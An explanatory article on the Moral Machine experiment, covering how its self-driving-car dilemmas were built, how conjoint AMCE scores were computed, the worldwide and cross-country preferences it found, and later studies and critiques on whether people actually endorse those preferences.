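# What the Moral Machine experiment found: public preferences about who a self-driving car should spare

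## How the experiment turned clicks into preference scores

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a public website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a paper in *Nature*, analysed 39.6 million of these decisions.

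The researchers had a practical reason for asking the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how a car should choose between victims, citizens who rejected the answer would keep their ordinary cars, and the ethicists' work "would be useless". The website did not test this prediction about what people will buy and tolerate, because visitors chose what a car should do and were not asked whether they would ride in one.

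The dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The Moral Machine replaces the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and the victims differ in much more than number. Earlier surveys had usually tested one preference at a time, or a simple combination of two or three. Awad and colleagues built a game because they wanted to test nine at once and compare countries, which required far more respondents than an ordinary survey can recruit.

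### The platform and its dilemmas

Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff had the idea for the site in a bakery near MIT about six months before the launch, while discussing a follow-up to their study of driverless-car ethics. Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, recall that they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to be shared. It opened on 23 June 2016 and crashed thirty minutes later. That October it twice reached the front page of Reddit, and YouTubers filmed themselves playing it. Awad later said in an interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, that the wish to reach more people led to some decisions that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment". For instance, the team kept text to a minimum and asked participants fewer questions about themselves than it would have liked.

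A visitor to the main part of the site sees two pictured outcomes and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one of the paper's examples, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. A button opens a written description for anyone unsure what the icons mean. The visitor clicks on one outcome, and the next dilemma appears. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explained in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they deliberately left out a third answer, such as slowing down in time, because a fully satisfying way out would have let people avoid the hard choice.

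Each group in a dilemma has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters. Twelve are male and female versions of six types: adult, elderly person, large person, athlete, executive and doctor. The other eight are a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six attributes, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other is fully random and can set any characters against any others. To build an age dilemma, the software draws one to five pairs of characters. Both members of a pair have the same sex and one is younger, such as a boy and a man, a man and an elderly man, or a boy and an elderly man. All the younger members go on one side and all the older ones on the other. "Young" in the results therefore means "younger", and the younger group may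 be adults facing pensioners. Gender dilemmas work the same way, with a female doctor opposite a male doctor, for example. For number, the software makes two identical groups and then adds one to four extra characters to one of them.

Three further attributes vary in every one of these twelve dilemmas:

- The car spares a given group either by staying on course or by swerving (two arrangements).
- The group sits in the car facing pedestrians, or walks in front of a car with passengers, or faces other pedestrians (three).
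- The crossing has no signal, or the group is crossing legally, or it is crossing illegally (three).

Together these give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 settings for any pair of groups. Awad and colleagues count 1,168,629 distinct pairs of groups for number, 193,038 for species, 58,547 for social status, 791 for gender, and 461 each for age and fitness. Multiplying the total of 1,421,927 pairs by 18 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, which most accounts round to 26 million. Over four-fifths of them concern number, and only about 8,300 concern age. This imbalance does little harm because every session includes two dilemmas for each of the six attributes, however many variants the attribute has.

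### How many decisions, and how many people

Accounts of the experiment often mix up its sample sizes.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 39.6 million | Decisions collected from 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017 |
| 35.2 million | Sample size given for the main worldwide estimate |
| About 2.3 million | Respondents |
| 492,921 | Respondents in the analysis of age, gender, education, income, politics and religion |
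| 233 | Countries and territories from which at least one decision came |
| 130 | Countries with at least 100 respondents, used in the cluster analysis |

The researchers dropped 33,838 answers that took longer than 30 minutes, which account for less than 1% of the gap between 39.6 million and 35.2 million. Most of the rest presumably comes from their rules about which dilemmas count towards which attribute. The demographic sample is much smaller because the survey that supplied it was optional and the team added it only in October 2016.

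Other published figures differ from these. MIT News wrote of 130 countries with at least 100 "responses", but the *Nature* paper requires 100 respondents, a much stricter threshold. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, point out that the public results site ranks only 117 of the 130 countries. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which used data from the same platform, gives over 3 million unique respondents by October 2017. That is more than the *Nature* paper gives for a period ending two months later, so the two teams probably counted people differently. The platform kept running after the *Nature* paper's cut-off date and eventually gathered 100 million decisions from about eight million people.

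### From choices to the AMCE

To turn clicks into scores, the authors used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many attributes at random and infers the weight of each from people's choices. Market researchers use it to learn what buyers value in a car. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, adapted it for political science and proposed the measure that the Moral Machine team adopted, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the difference that one attribute makes to the probability that respondents spare a group, averaged over all the other attributes. For age:

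AMCE = P(respondent spares the group, if it is the younger one) − P(respondent spares the group, if it is the older one)

Every dilemma becomes two rows of data, one per group, with a 1 if the visitor spared that group and a 0 if not. A linear regression of this column on an attribute then gives the difference between the averages for the attribute's two values. The site showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, so Awad and colleagues weighted the rows to keep this imbalance from biasing the other scores. They also adjusted the standard errors, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

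The AMCE for age is 0.49, which is the difference between the probability that visitors spared the younger group and the probability that they spared the older one. In every age dilemma the visitor spared exactly one of the two groups, so the probabilities add up to 1, and the larger is (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these decisions and the older group in about 25.5%. The preference for letting the car stay on course has an AMCE of 0.06, which by the same calculation is 53% against 47%.

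This conversion depends on the Moral Machine's rule of always pairing contrasting groups. In an ordinary conjoint survey about election candidates, a woman may face either a man or another woman. In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) warn that the AMCE for gender in such a survey is not the chance that a woman beats a man, a mistake they have seen in applied work. If half of the age dilemmas had compared groups of the same age, the same visitors with the same views would have produced an AMCE of about 0.245. The team acknowledges this effect in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. They later added a few dilemmas between similar groups but kept them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the scores for species, age, gender, fitness and status but leave the score for number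 unchanged. The gaps between attributes in the worldwide ranking therefore depend partly on the pairing rule.

The percentages are also shares of decisions, not of people. A figure of about 75% for sparing the young might mean that three visitors in four always spared the young and the fourth always spared the old, or that everyone spared the young about three times in four and made exceptions, say when the young were crossing illegally. A narrow majority could even favour sparing the old. If 49% of people spared the young every time and the other 51% did so just under half the time, the total would still be about 74.5%. That split is unlikely, but *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Bansak and colleagues defend the measure because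 it combines the direction and strength of preferences, but agree that it does not show how many people hold a preference. Typical conjoint data cannot supply that number either, because each person answers too few questions; a Moral Machine session contains only two dilemmas designed to test age.

### Testing the assumptions

An AMCE measures the effect of an attribute only if three assumptions hold. The first is that a visitor's answer does not depend on which dilemmas came before. Awad and colleagues checked this by computing the scores separately for each position in the sequence, from first to thirteenth, and found very similar values, with no change of direction. The second is that the answer does not depend on where an outcome appears on the screen, and the left-hand and right-hand outcomes gave nearly the same scores. The third is that the software assigned attributes at random. To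 check this, the researchers weighted the data once by the proportions they had designed and once by those that actually occurred, and the results barely changed.

The randomisation was not complete, however. Passengers, for example, never had a crossing signal, since they make no decision about crossing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, a reanalysis from the Toyota Research Institute, note that conjoint analysis requires a fully randomised design, which the Moral Machine lacked. The analysis in the Moral Machine paper's supplement removes the resulting bias by comparing passengers with pedestrians only where there is no signal, and legal with illegal crossing only among pedestrians. Each score therefore applies only to the kinds of dilemma used to calculate it.

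Zhang and colleagues also tested models on 15.2 million dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. A model that adds up a weight for each feature predicted 71.9% of choices, while a neural network that could also use combinations of features predicted 78.9%. People evidently weighed some features differently depending on the other features in the dilemma, and the nine scores average over those differences. This does not make the scores wrong, because the AMCE does not assume that attributes add up.

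In further checks, Awad and colleagues found larger scores among visitors who had opened the written description. This suggests that others sometimes misread the icons and that the published effects are slightly too small, though people who read descriptions may also be more careful in general. The order of preferences was the same on phones and desktop computers, and it did not change when only each visitor's first completed session was analysed. The second check matters because people saw a summary of their choices after 13 dilemmas and might have answered differently afterwards. The standard error for age is only 0.0008, but it measures only chance variation, not any bias that arises because the visitors, mostly young and male, selected themselves.

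### What the dilemmas left out

In these dilemmas, respondents knew for certain who each character was, such as a child or a doctor, and that one group would die. Icons for injury and for an unknown fate were available only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. No character was a relative or spouse of the respondent. Awad and colleagues concede that the certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project tractable. In their 2020 article, they add that realistic crashes would involve so many factors at once that no general preference could emerge from the answers.

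This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it does not connect the scores to what a car does on the road. The same article gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. The more room the car leaves on one side, the more risk it shifts to the other, and over millions of miles these small shifts determine who dies. Suppose two programs would each kill 20 people, but one would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while the other would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Someone who would always save a child over a pensioner when one of them must die may think differently about moving a one-in-a-million risk from one to the other, and AMCEs do not measure that second judgement. The article acknowledges that its data do not solve this statistical version of the problem and offers them as a starting point for experiments on it.

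## The worldwide preferences and whether people endorse them

Visitors to the Moral Machine cared most about sparing humans over pets and least about whether the car swerved. Awad and colleagues give exact worldwide scores for only two of the nine attributes, age and swerving, but their charts show the order of the rest. The last column below shows roughly how widely countries' scores varied, for the attributes where the paper charts them.

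| Rank | Preference | Worldwide AMCE | Country scores (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans over pets | Above 0.49 | |
| 2 | More characters over fewer | Above 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 3 | Younger over older | 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | Legal over illegal crossing | Below 0.49 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| 5 | Higher over lower status | Below 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 6 | Fit over large | Below 0.49 | |
| 7 | Female over male | Below 0.49 | 0 to 0.3 |
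| 8 | Pedestrians over passengers | Below 0.49 | |
| 9 | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | |

"Higher status" here means an executive rather than a homeless person. The team left doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of this score to keep its meaning clear, though including them gave a similar result. The "fit" group is either athletes compared with average adults or average adults compared with large people. The score for number is an average over dilemmas with one to four extra characters, and two extra characters had about the average effect.

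The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers may not predict what people would buy. Three of the Moral Machine's authors had earlier surveyed nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, participants thought a car should treat occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its occupants first.

### Single characters

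The paper also ranks 18 characters by how much their chance of being spared differs from that of an ordinary adult man or woman. The ranking uses only the fully random dilemmas in which one side had a single character. The order from most to least often spared is baby in a stroller, girl, boy, pregnant woman, male doctor, female doctor, female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive, large woman, large man, homeless person, elderly man, elderly woman, dog, criminal, cat.

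A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. The cat's difference is small compared with the score for humans over pets, probably because a lone character in a random dilemma often faced a group, and many visitors would have saved the group whoever was on the other side.

The low ranking of criminals drew criticism. Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, told Scientific American that people "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". However, dogs ranked higher because they survived more often against random opponents, and the ranking is not based on direct choices between dogs and criminals.

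### How the ranking depends on the design

Age ranked third partly because the site always paired contrasting groups. Awad and colleagues estimated that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the scores for age and four other attributes, including species, but not the score for number. They also expected the scores for legality, swerving and sparing pedestrians over passengers to rise, presumably because people choosing between two similar groups have little else to base their choice on.

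The scores for age and species would then both halve, leaving age at about 0.245 and species still ahead of it. Number would move into first place, since species could stay ahead only if its present score were above 0.98. Law would overtake age unless its worldwide score is now below 0.245, and most country scores for law appear to be higher than that. If law did overtake it, age would come fourth at best, and it could fall further if visitors relied heavily on the car's course whenever the groups were alike.

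The team thought that including such dilemmas would make the comparison between attributes unfair, but the comparison was already uneven without them. When one group crossed legally and the other illegally, the groups almost always differed in something else too, such as species or number, so visitors had another attribute to consider besides legality. Many age dilemmas, by contrast, had no crossing signal. Visitors spared the younger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas that tested age, and a different mix of dilemmas would not change that, but age's rank as the third strongest preference holds only for this mix.

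### Who answered

Awad and colleagues compared respondents who had completed the optional survey by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. They split each characteristic into two groups, mostly from opposite ends of a scale, such as people earning less than $10,000 a year and those earning more than $80,000. All nine preferences had the same direction in all twelve groups. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women's preference was stronger.

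These characteristics are correlated (the female respondents tended to be younger), so the team also ran regressions that included all six at once. The paper reports that men were "0.06% less inclined to spare females" and that a rise of one standard deviation in religiosity went with "0.09% more inclination to spare humans", but the correct figures are almost certainly 6 and 9 percentage points. The outcome in these regressions was 1 if the respondent made the more popular choice and 0 if not, so a coefficient of 0.06 means a difference of 6 decisions in a hundred, rather than the 6 in ten thousand that "0.06%" implies. The paper also describes all the effects as "below 0.1", which fits coefficients on that scale, and an earlier manuscript by Awad and colleagues gives the religiosity figure as 0.09, without a percent sign.

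A respondent's own gender matters a good deal to the preference for sparing women over men, although it does not reverse it. If men spare the female group 6 percentage points less often than women do, they spare the male group 6 points more often, so men's and women's AMCEs for gender differ by 0.12. That is large, given that country scores for gender only run from about 0 to 0.3. This qualifies the paper's conclusion that individual differences have "no sizable impact".

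The sample was far from representative of the world's population. About 70% of participants were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. If the 6-point difference is right, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would raise the worldwide score for gender by only about 0.02. A harder problem is that people who chose to play may differ from people of the same age and sex who did not.

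The team tested the effect of the skew for the United States. It sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share in a census survey of 15 million records. It then gave more weight to respondents from under-sampled cells. Twenty cells had no respondents, but they covered less than 4% of the population. Reweighting barely changed the five strongest preferences, and only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers moved much.

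This is good evidence that the basic demographics of the American sample did not produce the main results. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot correct for self-selection within a demographic cell, and they did not repeat it for the other 129 countries in their cross-country analysis. The worldwide scores also depend on how many respondents each country supplied. One country supplied 448,125, about a fifth of the total, while others supplied barely a hundred. Awad and colleagues suggest treating the sample as representative of tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That may be the right population for predicting sales, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who never own one.

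### Letting people choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine had to favour one group or the other, so the site was poorly suited to detecting a wish to treat people equally. A representative sample would not solve this problem. In 2019 they ran three studies to find out what people would choose if equal treatment were an option.

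For the first, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matched to each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. Participants answered eight questions about general policy, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. A randomly assigned group of 1,129 chose between two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

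Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

The preference for sparing women in Bigman and Gray's forced condition had the same direction as in the Moral Machine but was much stronger, although they say the two sets of results match closely. Even an AMCE of 0.3, at the top of the range for countries, means visitors spared the female group only 65% of the time. The difference probably arose because Moral Machine visitors could also consider crossing signals or the car's course, whereas the survey question gave people only gender to decide on. A near-unanimous answer to a forced question can therefore come from a weak preference that people use only to break a tie.

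The second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, replaced "treat equally" with a blunter option, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawbreaking, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Support for ignoring age was also weaker, at 61.1%, compared with 77.3% for treating young and old equally in the first study (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*).

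In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One took account only of structural features, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also took account of personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is weaker evidence against using personal features than it seems, because participants had to accept or reject them all together. Neither car matched the views of someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to discriminate by sex or wealth.

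Bigman and Gray also use a thought experiment to argue that a forced choice can expose a bias that people would not want anyone to act on. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) responded with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* in the same issue of *Nature*. They agreed that the method can affect the result and that their site gave people no way to state a preference for equality. But they argued that visitors could still have acted on such a preference. Each dilemma varied at least two things, so someone who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided based on something else, such as the car's course. If millions had done so, age would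 have dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

The age score limits how many people could have ignored age. People who ignore age add nothing to the score on average, and even someone who always spares the young adds at most 1. A score of 0.49 therefore means that at most 51% of the decisions in age dilemmas came from people who ignored age. That is well below the 77.3% who chose equality in Bigman and Gray's first study, and below the 61.1% in their second. The Moral Machine results therefore do conflict with theirs on age. Either the two samples held different views, or people endorse equality as a general policy but favour the young when looking at a particular child and a particular pensioner. The results hardly conflict on gender, because the low gender score is compatible with a large majority having ignored it.

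In their reply, Awad and colleagues mainly criticized the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study, where the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate version of the third would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that the blunter wording of the second study had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the change of sample, since the second study used an ordinary online panel. Even after the drop, most people chose to ignore gender, fitness, status and age.

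The team also had unpublished data. After a session, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each attribute should matter. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant treating them equally. The results from 585,531 users partly supported both sides. Preferences on species, number, age and law remained strong, with most users setting those sliders away from the middle. For gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, the most common setting was equality. The one clear reversal was on status, where users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality. The team concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias against lower-status victims that users would not want cars to act on, which is close to Bigman and Gray's point.

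Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. Anyone who left a slider alone therefore repeated those choices. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the one that was adjusted least often. The team therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. The starting point may still have kept those users from moving a slider as far as the middle. But it did not stop users from dropping the preference for high status, which makes it harder to attribute the preference for the young to the starting point alone.

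### Later tests

"Treat equally" does not specify what a car should do when it must hit someone. Paulo and colleagues, who include Bigman, argue that "impartiality" better describes what people want, and that it only rules out certain reasons for a decision. An impartial car still needs a rule for choosing, and impartial rules can have very different results. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is to one side, a car that always stays on course will kill the woman, while a car that chooses at random gives each an equal chance of being spared.

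The three researchers asked 102 people whom a self-driving car should spare in each of three pairs: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. The rules were staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the two victims. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall, most often when it was staying on course (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%).

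The type of victim made a bigger difference. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of answers about gender and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age. In the other 59% they chose to save the child. With 102 participants, these figures could be off by up to about ten percentage points, which is too little to bring the age figure up to even the lower of Bigman and Gray's two results. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the gap, since they offered concrete rules while the earlier study left "equally" undefined. Their alternation option also mentioned the killing explicitly, which addresses the main objection in the Moral Machine team's reply.

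The 59% fits the Moral Machine's result quite well. If the participants who chose impartiality had ignored age on the website, the whole group would have produced an AMCE of about 0.59. The Moral Machine's figure of 0.49 is lower, but it also covers pairs closer in age, such as an adult and a pensioner, where the preference is probably weaker.

Two 2021 studies summarised by Paulo and colleagues support the idea that many people reject deliberate selection. De Freitas and Cikara found that cars programmed to kill a particular social group caused more outrage than cars that chose at random, even when the victims were not from the group that participants favoured. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz found that participants preferred random outcomes in both hypothetical decisions and decisions with real incentives.

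*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more realistic presentation changes people's judgments. The researchers showed 204 people, mostly students, traffic scenarios as either flat drawings or 3D animations, and asked them to rate the relevance of various considerations from 1 to 5. In scenarios with a high probability of harm, the animations raised the average rating for a pedestrian's moral responsibility from 3.12 to 3.55. They made no significant difference to ratings for "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years of life, a common argument for saving the young. Social status averaged below 2 in both formats, in line with the slider results. The researchers tested the two groups about a year apart, and the formats differed in colour, depth and movement, so it is unclear which difference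 caused the changes.

Gros and colleagues also included scenarios with little or no probability of harm, such as a car choosing its position on a narrow road between two pedestrians. These are closer to everyday driving than a brake failure in which someone is certain to die. People who saw drawings gave fair innings an average rating of about 3.1 in the dangerous scenarios and 2.6 in the safer ones, and people who saw animations gave it 3.0 and 2.5. Age seemed somewhat less relevant to these participants when the car only distributed small risks, though they were rating a consideration, not choosing whom to save.

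## Three clusters of countries and what they correlate with

Visitors from different countries mostly favoured the same groups, but these preferences were stronger in some countries than in others. To see which countries resembled one another, Awad and colleagues located visitors by IP address and built a profile of nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

### Grouping the countries

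Some preferences vary between countries much more than others. Charts in the supplement show country scores for sparing humans over pets running from about 0.3 to 0.7, while those for staying on course run only from about 0 to 0.1. To stop species from dominating the comparison, the team turned each AMCE into a z-score:

z = (country's AMCE − average AMCE of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

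A country with a z-score of 1 for age favors the young more strongly than the average country does, by one standard deviation. The team measured the distance between two countries by squaring the gap between their z-scores on each of the nine attributes, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Ward's method then builds clusters from the bottom up. It starts with 130 groups of one country each and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total variation within groups. If the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ countries, and their average profiles lie a distance d apart, merging them adds

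n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d²

The result is a tree in which very similar countries join near the tips and whole regions join near the trunk. The tree has three main branches, which the team named Western, Eastern and Southern.

Z-scores give all nine attributes equal weight, whatever their practical importance. A gap of 0.01 on staying on course counts about as much as a gap of 0.04 on species, because the range for species is about four times as wide.

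Small samples are a bigger problem. The smallest of the 130 had 101 respondents. Visitors made about 17 decisions each on average, and roughly two in thirteen tested age, so a country that size would have about 260 decisions about age. Its AMCE would have a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction, yet nearly all countries score between 0.4 and 0.6. A country with so few respondents could therefore land almost anywhere in the ranking by chance. With 10,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 0.01.

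### Who belongs to each cluster

| Cluster | Typical members | Less expected members | Preferences compared with other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Italy | Singapore, Sri Lanka, Vietnam, Bangladesh | Stronger for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Armenia, North Macedonia | Weaker for the young and for higher status |
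| Southern | Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, France, Morocco | Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia, Turkey, Mongolia | Stronger for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

The three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who crossed legally.

Most Latin American countries form their own branch within the Southern cluster. Awad and colleagues describe some of the other members as countries with French influence, which fits France, Morocco, Algeria, New Caledonia and Réunion, but not Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia or Mongolia, which are in the same branch as France. Spain is in the Western cluster, next to Portugal. When the team cut the tree into nine smaller clusters, Brazil was grouped with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan rather than with its neighbours.

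A cluster's average can be a poor guide to a particular country. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reported that Japan ranked first for sparing pedestrians over passengers, although the clusters barely differ on that preference.

### Differences of strength, seldom of direction

A negative z-score means that a preference is weaker than average, and it is easy to misread as the opposite preference. The public results site invites a similar mistake. It rescales each country's AMCE so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

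score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

Ng and Kasneci checked this formula against the open data and give Japan a score of 0.00 for sparing more people and the United States a score of 0.68. Japan's zero means it had the weakest preference for the larger group among the 117 countries on the site. Country AMCEs for number run from about 0.4 to 0.6, so Japanese visitors still saved the larger group in roughly 70% of the dilemmas that tested number, compared with about 77% for Americans.

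The Southern cluster's preference for humans over pets is weak only compared with that of other clusters. Even in the country with the lowest score in any cluster, about 0.3, visitors spared the humans about 65% of the time. Countries can favour opposite choices only where some of them score close to zero, as they do on gender, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course versus swerving. On gender, Awad and colleagues found that visitors in nearly all countries favoured women.

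### How firm the clusters are

The clusters may have reflected the language of the website, especially since France was grouped with several French-speaking territories. To check this, the team repeated the analysis using only answers from visitors who had decided from the pictures without opening the written description. The same three clusters appeared, with differences described in the supplement as "minimal changes". However, those changes mostly involved the French-related countries, where an effect of language was most suspected. Spain's place outside the Latin American branch is better evidence that a shared language does not determine the result.

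The team also compared its clusters with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses an international survey of values to place countries in groups such as Protestant, Confucian and Latin American. The map has nine groups, so for this test Awad and colleagues cut their tree into nine clusters instead of three. They used two measures:

- Purity labels each cluster with its most common cultural group and counts the countries that fit the label. The result was 0.59, which corresponds to 63 of 107 countries.
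- Maximum matching is stricter, because it pairs each cluster with a different cultural group. The result was 0.54, or 58 of 107 countries.

Both figures were far higher than those for 1,000 random groupings. The profiles evidently carry cultural information, but about four in ten countries did not match, and random grouping is a weak baseline. The test also provides little evidence on whether three is the right number of clusters.

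Neither of the two measures of fit ranks Ward's method first at three clusters. The team compared it with two other ways of building the tree and with K-means, a method that sorts countries directly into a chosen number of groups. On the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the separation between clusters with the spread inside them, Ward's method scored higher than the other two trees when there were fewer than 20 clusters, but K-means scored higher still. On the silhouette index, which measures how much closer each country is to its own cluster than to the next one, a tree that used average distances scored highest when there were fewer than ten clusters. Awad and colleagues also preferred a tree because it shows smaller groups inside larger ones. But the method produces a tree even when countries differ only gradually, so the three clusters are best read as a convenient summary of the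 profiles, with uncertain borders.

### What the preferences correlate with

Awad and colleagues next tested whether the scores were correlated with known differences between countries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how countries rank on two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for.

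| Characteristic of the country | Moral Machine result | Rank correlation | Countries | Share of variance in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 | 25% |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 | 18% |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 | 9% |
| GDP per head | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 | 12% |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 | 17% |
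| Women's health and survival | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 | 8% |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US profile | 0.49 | 72 | 24% |

These relationships are modest. With a correlation of 0.30, if you picked two countries at random, the one with the stronger rule of law would also have the stronger preference for sparing the lawful about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

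**Individualism.** The team suggests that people in individualistic cultures care more about saving the larger number because they value each separate life, while people in collectivistic cultures favour the young less because they respect the old. The individualism index comes from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who relied largely on surveys of IBM employees. Most Latin American countries fit the second explanation poorly, because they score low on Hofstede's index but belong to the cluster with the strongest preference for the young. The two correlations also overlap, since countries that strongly favour the larger group tend to favour the young as well (a correlation of 0.65).

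That overlap probably isn't mainly due to visitors in some countries clicking more carelessly. Carelessness would weaken all their preferences at once, but the preference for humans over pets hardly correlates with either of the other two.

**Law.** Awad and colleagues think that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions tolerate illegal crossing more because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. They also report that a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally. That figure looks too large, because the supplement's charts show country scores for this preference only between about 0.25 and 0.45. With that range, a correlation of 0.30 implies a rise of little more than one percentage point.

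Awad and colleagues offer two explanations for why people in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or egalitarian norms may reduce both inequality and this preference. In the supplement, they concede a third possibility. Higher-status people were probably over-represented among visitors to the site, especially in unequal countries. If they favoured people like themselves, unequal countries would have higher scores even if ordinary citizens everywhere held the same views. A small bias would be enough, since each standard deviation of inequality corresponds to a difference of only two or three hundredths in the AMCE. The published correlations cannot separate the three explanations.

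**Women's survival.** The index combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the sex ratio at birth, which falls when parents abort or kill girls. "The Moral Machine experiment" interprets the correlation to mean that respondents see men as more expendable in countries that devalue women's lives less. This correlation is the weakest in the table.

The more a country's answers to the World Values Survey differed from American answers, the more its Moral Machine profile differed from the American one. The rank correlation was even higher, at 0.58, for genetic distance from the United States, which the team used as a measure of how long ago populations separated. The idea is that peoples with a longer shared history have more culture in common; the genes used in the measure do not affect behaviour.

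Both relationships held in regressions that controlled for geographical distance from the United States. Cultural and geographical distance together explained 18% of the variation, compared with 6% for genetic and geographical distance. Sampling error may account for part of both correlations, because the regressions did not adjust for sample size. Noise in a small sample makes a country's profile look more different from the American one on average, and countries culturally remote from the United States may well have had fewer visitors.

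### Different visitors in different countries

Awad and colleagues argue that the correlations support the validity of their data despite the self-selected sample. They are partly right, since pure noise would not correlate with national institutions or with values measured in surveys. But a bias that varied from country to country could also produce these correlations, and there is good reason to expect one.

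The website was available only in English until November 2016, and eventually in ten languages. Turkish and Indonesian were not among them, so visitors from Turkey and Indonesia were probably more educated, relative to their compatriots, than visitors from Britain. Internet access also depends on national wealth, which is one of the variables in the correlations. The team reweighted responses by demographics only for the United States.

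Selection could also hide real differences between countries, because young graduates who enjoy online games about self-driving cars may resemble each other across borders more than their parents do. The direction of the error is therefore unknown and may differ from one preference to the next.

### Related countries as separate cases

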